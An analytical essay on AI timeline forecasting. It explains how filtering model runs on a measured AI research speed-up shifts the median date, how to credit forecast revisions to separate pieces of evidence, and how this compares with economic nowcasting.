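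An invented model with two inputs shows the mechanism. The first input is how much AI sped up research in May 2026. The second is whether the speed-up minus 1 doubles, quadruples or grows eightfold every six months. The milestone arrives when the speed-up reaches 7.4x. The inputs are independent, and the headings show their probabilities. Each cell gives the speed-up in November and the months from then to the milestone.

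| Speed-up in May | Doubles (70%) | Quadruples (20%) | Grows eightfold (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (80%) | 1.2x, 30 months | 1.4x, 12 months | 1.8x, 6 months |
| 1.2x (15%) | 1.4x, 24 months | 1.8x, 9 months | 2.6x, 4 months |
| 1.4x (5%) | 1.8x, 18 months | 2.6x, 6 months | 4.2x, 2 months |

The median is 30 months, because 56% of runs fall in the top left cell. If someone measures a speed-up of 1.8x in November, only the three cells on the diagonal match that measurement. They contain 80, 30 and 35 of every 1,000 runs. The median of these 145 runs is six months.

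The filter has raised the probability of eightfold growth from 10% to 55% and lowered the probability of a 1.1x start from 80% to 55%. The two inputs were independent before the measurement, but among the cases that pass the filter, the speed-up in May determines growth exactly.

### Why new input distributions are not enough

A modeller could still read each input's new distribution off the survivors and substitute the two distributions as if they were ordinary revisions. This does not reproduce the filtered forecast:

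| Months to the milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both new distributions, drawn independently | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Filtered runs | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The independent draws bring back combinations that the measurement had excluded, such as a high start with eightfold growth. Only 41% of the draws give a speed-up of 1.8x in November, so most of them contradict the evidence that justified the new distributions.

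The median is still right in this example, but it can be wrong too. Suppose each of two inputs is fast in 60% of runs, and the milestone arrives in 2027 if both are fast and in 2032 otherwise. Both are fast in 36% of runs, so the median is 2032. A forecaster then learns that at least one of them is fast. Both are fast in 43% of the remaining runs, so the median should stay at 2032. But each input is now fast in 71% of those runs, and if the modeller draws the two independently at that rate, both are fast in 51% of runs and the median moves to 2027.

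Rothe's method for wages has a separate item for changes in how the inputs vary together, so its items add up to the total change in the median. The new distributions would bring the date forward five years, and the new link between the inputs would put it back five. It is strange to describe the evidence as two five-year shifts when the median did not move.

### How many runs survive?

Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. If the filter kept only the runs at or above 1.7x, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 would remain. With 400 runs, the sampling error of the median would be √(10,000 / 400) = 5 times as large, if the spread of dates near the median stayed the same.

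The spread probably became much smaller here. Half of the filtered runs reach the milestone by February 2027, about three months after the measurement. Even with a density of one per year at the median, 400 runs would give an error in the median of about nine days. A second condition could still reduce the sample to a handful. If one survivor in ten also matched it, 40 runs would remain and the error would roughly triple.

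A bigger worry is that the survivors come from the tails of the input distributions, which forecasters have had little reason to think about carefully. In the invented model, suppose the probability of eightfold growth is 5% instead of 10%, and the probability of quadrupling is five points higher. The old median is still 30 months, so nobody looking at the original forecast would notice the difference. But after the filter, the median is nine months instead of six.

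The modeller also has to choose how wide a range of speed-ups the filter accepts, because a simulated speed-up is almost never exactly 1.7x. METR's uncertainty is wide, which is an argument for giving partial weight to runs well away from 1.7x instead of using a sharp cut-off.

### Crediting pieces of evidence

Forecasters can divide a shift like this among pieces of evidence. Let M(S) be the median after filtering on every piece of evidence in the set S. First-in effects, last-in effects and Shapley shares then work as they do for inputs. Each M(S) is a forecast that someone could have held after seeing only the evidence in S.

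Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This made the forecast later because the two conditions together imply a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, which is slower than the typical rise in the runs that satisfied the November condition alone.

In the invented model, a measurement of 1.2x in May leaves only one cell of the diagonal, with a wait of nine months. The two measurements together bring the date forward by 21 months, which divides as follows:

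| Months earlier | November measurement | May measurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November counted first | 24 | −3 | 21 |
| May counted first | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Average | 19.5 | 1.5 | 21 |

Even the direction of the May measurement's effect depends on the order in which the measurements are added. Considered alone, it shortens the wait from 30 months to 24, because 1.2x is higher than expected. Once the November measurement is included, the most likely history is a 1.1x start followed by eightfold growth. Adding the May measurement then rules out that history and leaves one with slower growth, so it lengthens the wait. A forecaster who lists such a measurement as a reason for later timelines is reporting its last-in effect, and someone who had seen only that measurement might correctly call it a reason for earlier ones.

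Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest of many sources of evidence behind their new forecasts, but they had not seen it in isolation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, points to an overlapping source in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anyone who believed the filing should have been less surprised by the METR report.

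The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He argues that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, because the leading companies were already describing their internal pace of development. On this view, the METR report deserves much less credit, and some of the November shift should be attributed to earlier evidence that forecasters had underweighted.

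The August update gives this some support. Lifland and colleagues used surveys of Anthropic's staff to calculate that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every three and a half months, after correcting for an unusually capable model. Kokotajlo chose half the 4x uplift staff reported and, partly out of deference to other forecasters, a slower doubling time. With the survey's figures, his simple uplift model gives late May 2027 for the Automated Coder, about a year earlier than the date he got. A forecaster who had trusted the survey would have made a large part of the November revision in August.

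There were good reasons to distrust it. Staff reported speed-ups of up to 12x in informal polls in October, and Tadepalli shows how implausible such answers are. Under Greenblatt's model, even 7x would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which imply a speed-up of only about 1.3x.

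METR treated the Anthropic polls as very loose evidence, so METR's performance data may have made forecasters take the polls more seriously. If so, the two sources reinforced each other instead of overlapping, and whichever one a forecaster counted last would get more credit.

### News in economic forecasts

Economists have a standard way of crediting evidence for a revised forecast. A nowcast estimates a quantity such as this quarter's economic growth before the official figure exists. The Staff Nowcast of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York does this for American GDP, and it comes with a table of how much each data release moved the estimate. The method is due to Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno, who showed that in a linear model:

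change in the nowcast = Σ weight × (actual figure − expected figure)

The term in brackets is the "news" in a release. If the model predicted that industrial production would grow 0.2% and it grew 0.5%, a weight of 0.4 would raise the nowcast by 0.12 points. A release that matches the prediction doesn't change the nowcast, however important the series is.

The credits always add up to the total revision. The model calculates weights jointly for releases that come out together, so order matters only for releases on different days. Nowcasters take that order from the release calendar. Suppose two surveys measure the same quantity, each with an error variance equal to the variance of the model's forecast, and both come out three points above that forecast. If they appear together, each gets a weight of one third and adds one point. If one appears a week earlier, it adds 1.5 points. The other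 is then only 1.5 points above the updated forecast, so it adds half a point.

The formula relies on a linear model with normally distributed errors, in which a release has the same weight whether the surprise is small or large. A filtered timeline model behaves differently. In the invented model, the median depends on the November measurement like this:

| Speed-up measured in November | Median months to the milestone |
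|---|---|
| 1.2x | 30 |
| 1.4x | 12 |
| 1.8x | 6 |
| 2.6x | 4 |
| 4.2x | 2 |

Going from 1.2x to 1.4x saves 18 months, while going from 1.4x to 1.8x, a change twice as large, saves only six, so no single weight fits both changes. A table like this would still be useful for a forecaster to publish, because the size of the measurement is in dispute. A reader who agreed with Tadepalli that AI's contribution was nearer 1.4x than 1.7x could look up the corresponding forecast.

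Nowcasters also estimate their weights from many past quarters for which the official figure was later published. AI timeline forecasters have no past Superhuman AI Researchers from which to estimate how much a speed-up in research should move the date, so that weight comes entirely from the structure of the model.

That matters even more for later milestones. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR measured how much AI research has accelerated, which doesn't show whether automating that research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. A shortage of data in those other areas, heR argues, could slow progress. The filter moves the later milestone only because the model treats it as a further stage of the same progress. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept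 METR's measurement and barely change this part of the forecast.

### When the surprise counts against the model

Nowcasters usually calculate the news with the model's parameters fixed. But a result that had less than a 4% chance under the forecasters' most aggressive distribution is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of a model, and gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance if the model was right and a 40% chance if it was too slow. Seeing the speed-up would raise the probability that the model is too slow from 20% to 71%. Filtering alone leaves out this update, because it only selects the unusual runs that fit the result and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

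The AI Futures Project therefore compared the filtered model with simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
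| Tom Davidson's toy model | 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid 2028 |

These dates are less independent than their number suggests. The research taste method is a simplified version of the group's main model, and several other methods rely on Anthropic's own reports. Davidson's toy model gives its date only if better software alone can sustain an explosion in AI progress.

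As with the May condition, the date from the uplift-per-index-point method depends on an assumption. The method gives December if the self-reported uplift is accurate, but July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, because the same present speed-up then implies a faster rise. Most of the methods point to the second half of 2027, and all the forecasters concluded that the milestone would likely arrive that year unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

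Lifland and colleagues also looked for what had gone wrong in the model, considering changes to both its parameters and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations concerned coding by AI just short of the Automated Coder. The group had already scaled back the modeled help from AI short of a milestone in December 2025.

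If the group does revise the model, the attribution of the November shift will depend on whether it revises before or after filtering. If it first raises the help that AI gives before the milestone, a speed-up of 1.7x would be less surprising, so the filter would move the median less and most of the shift would be listed as a correction to the model. If it filters first, most of the shift would be attributed to the METR report and little to the correction. The report would be the reason for the correction in either case.
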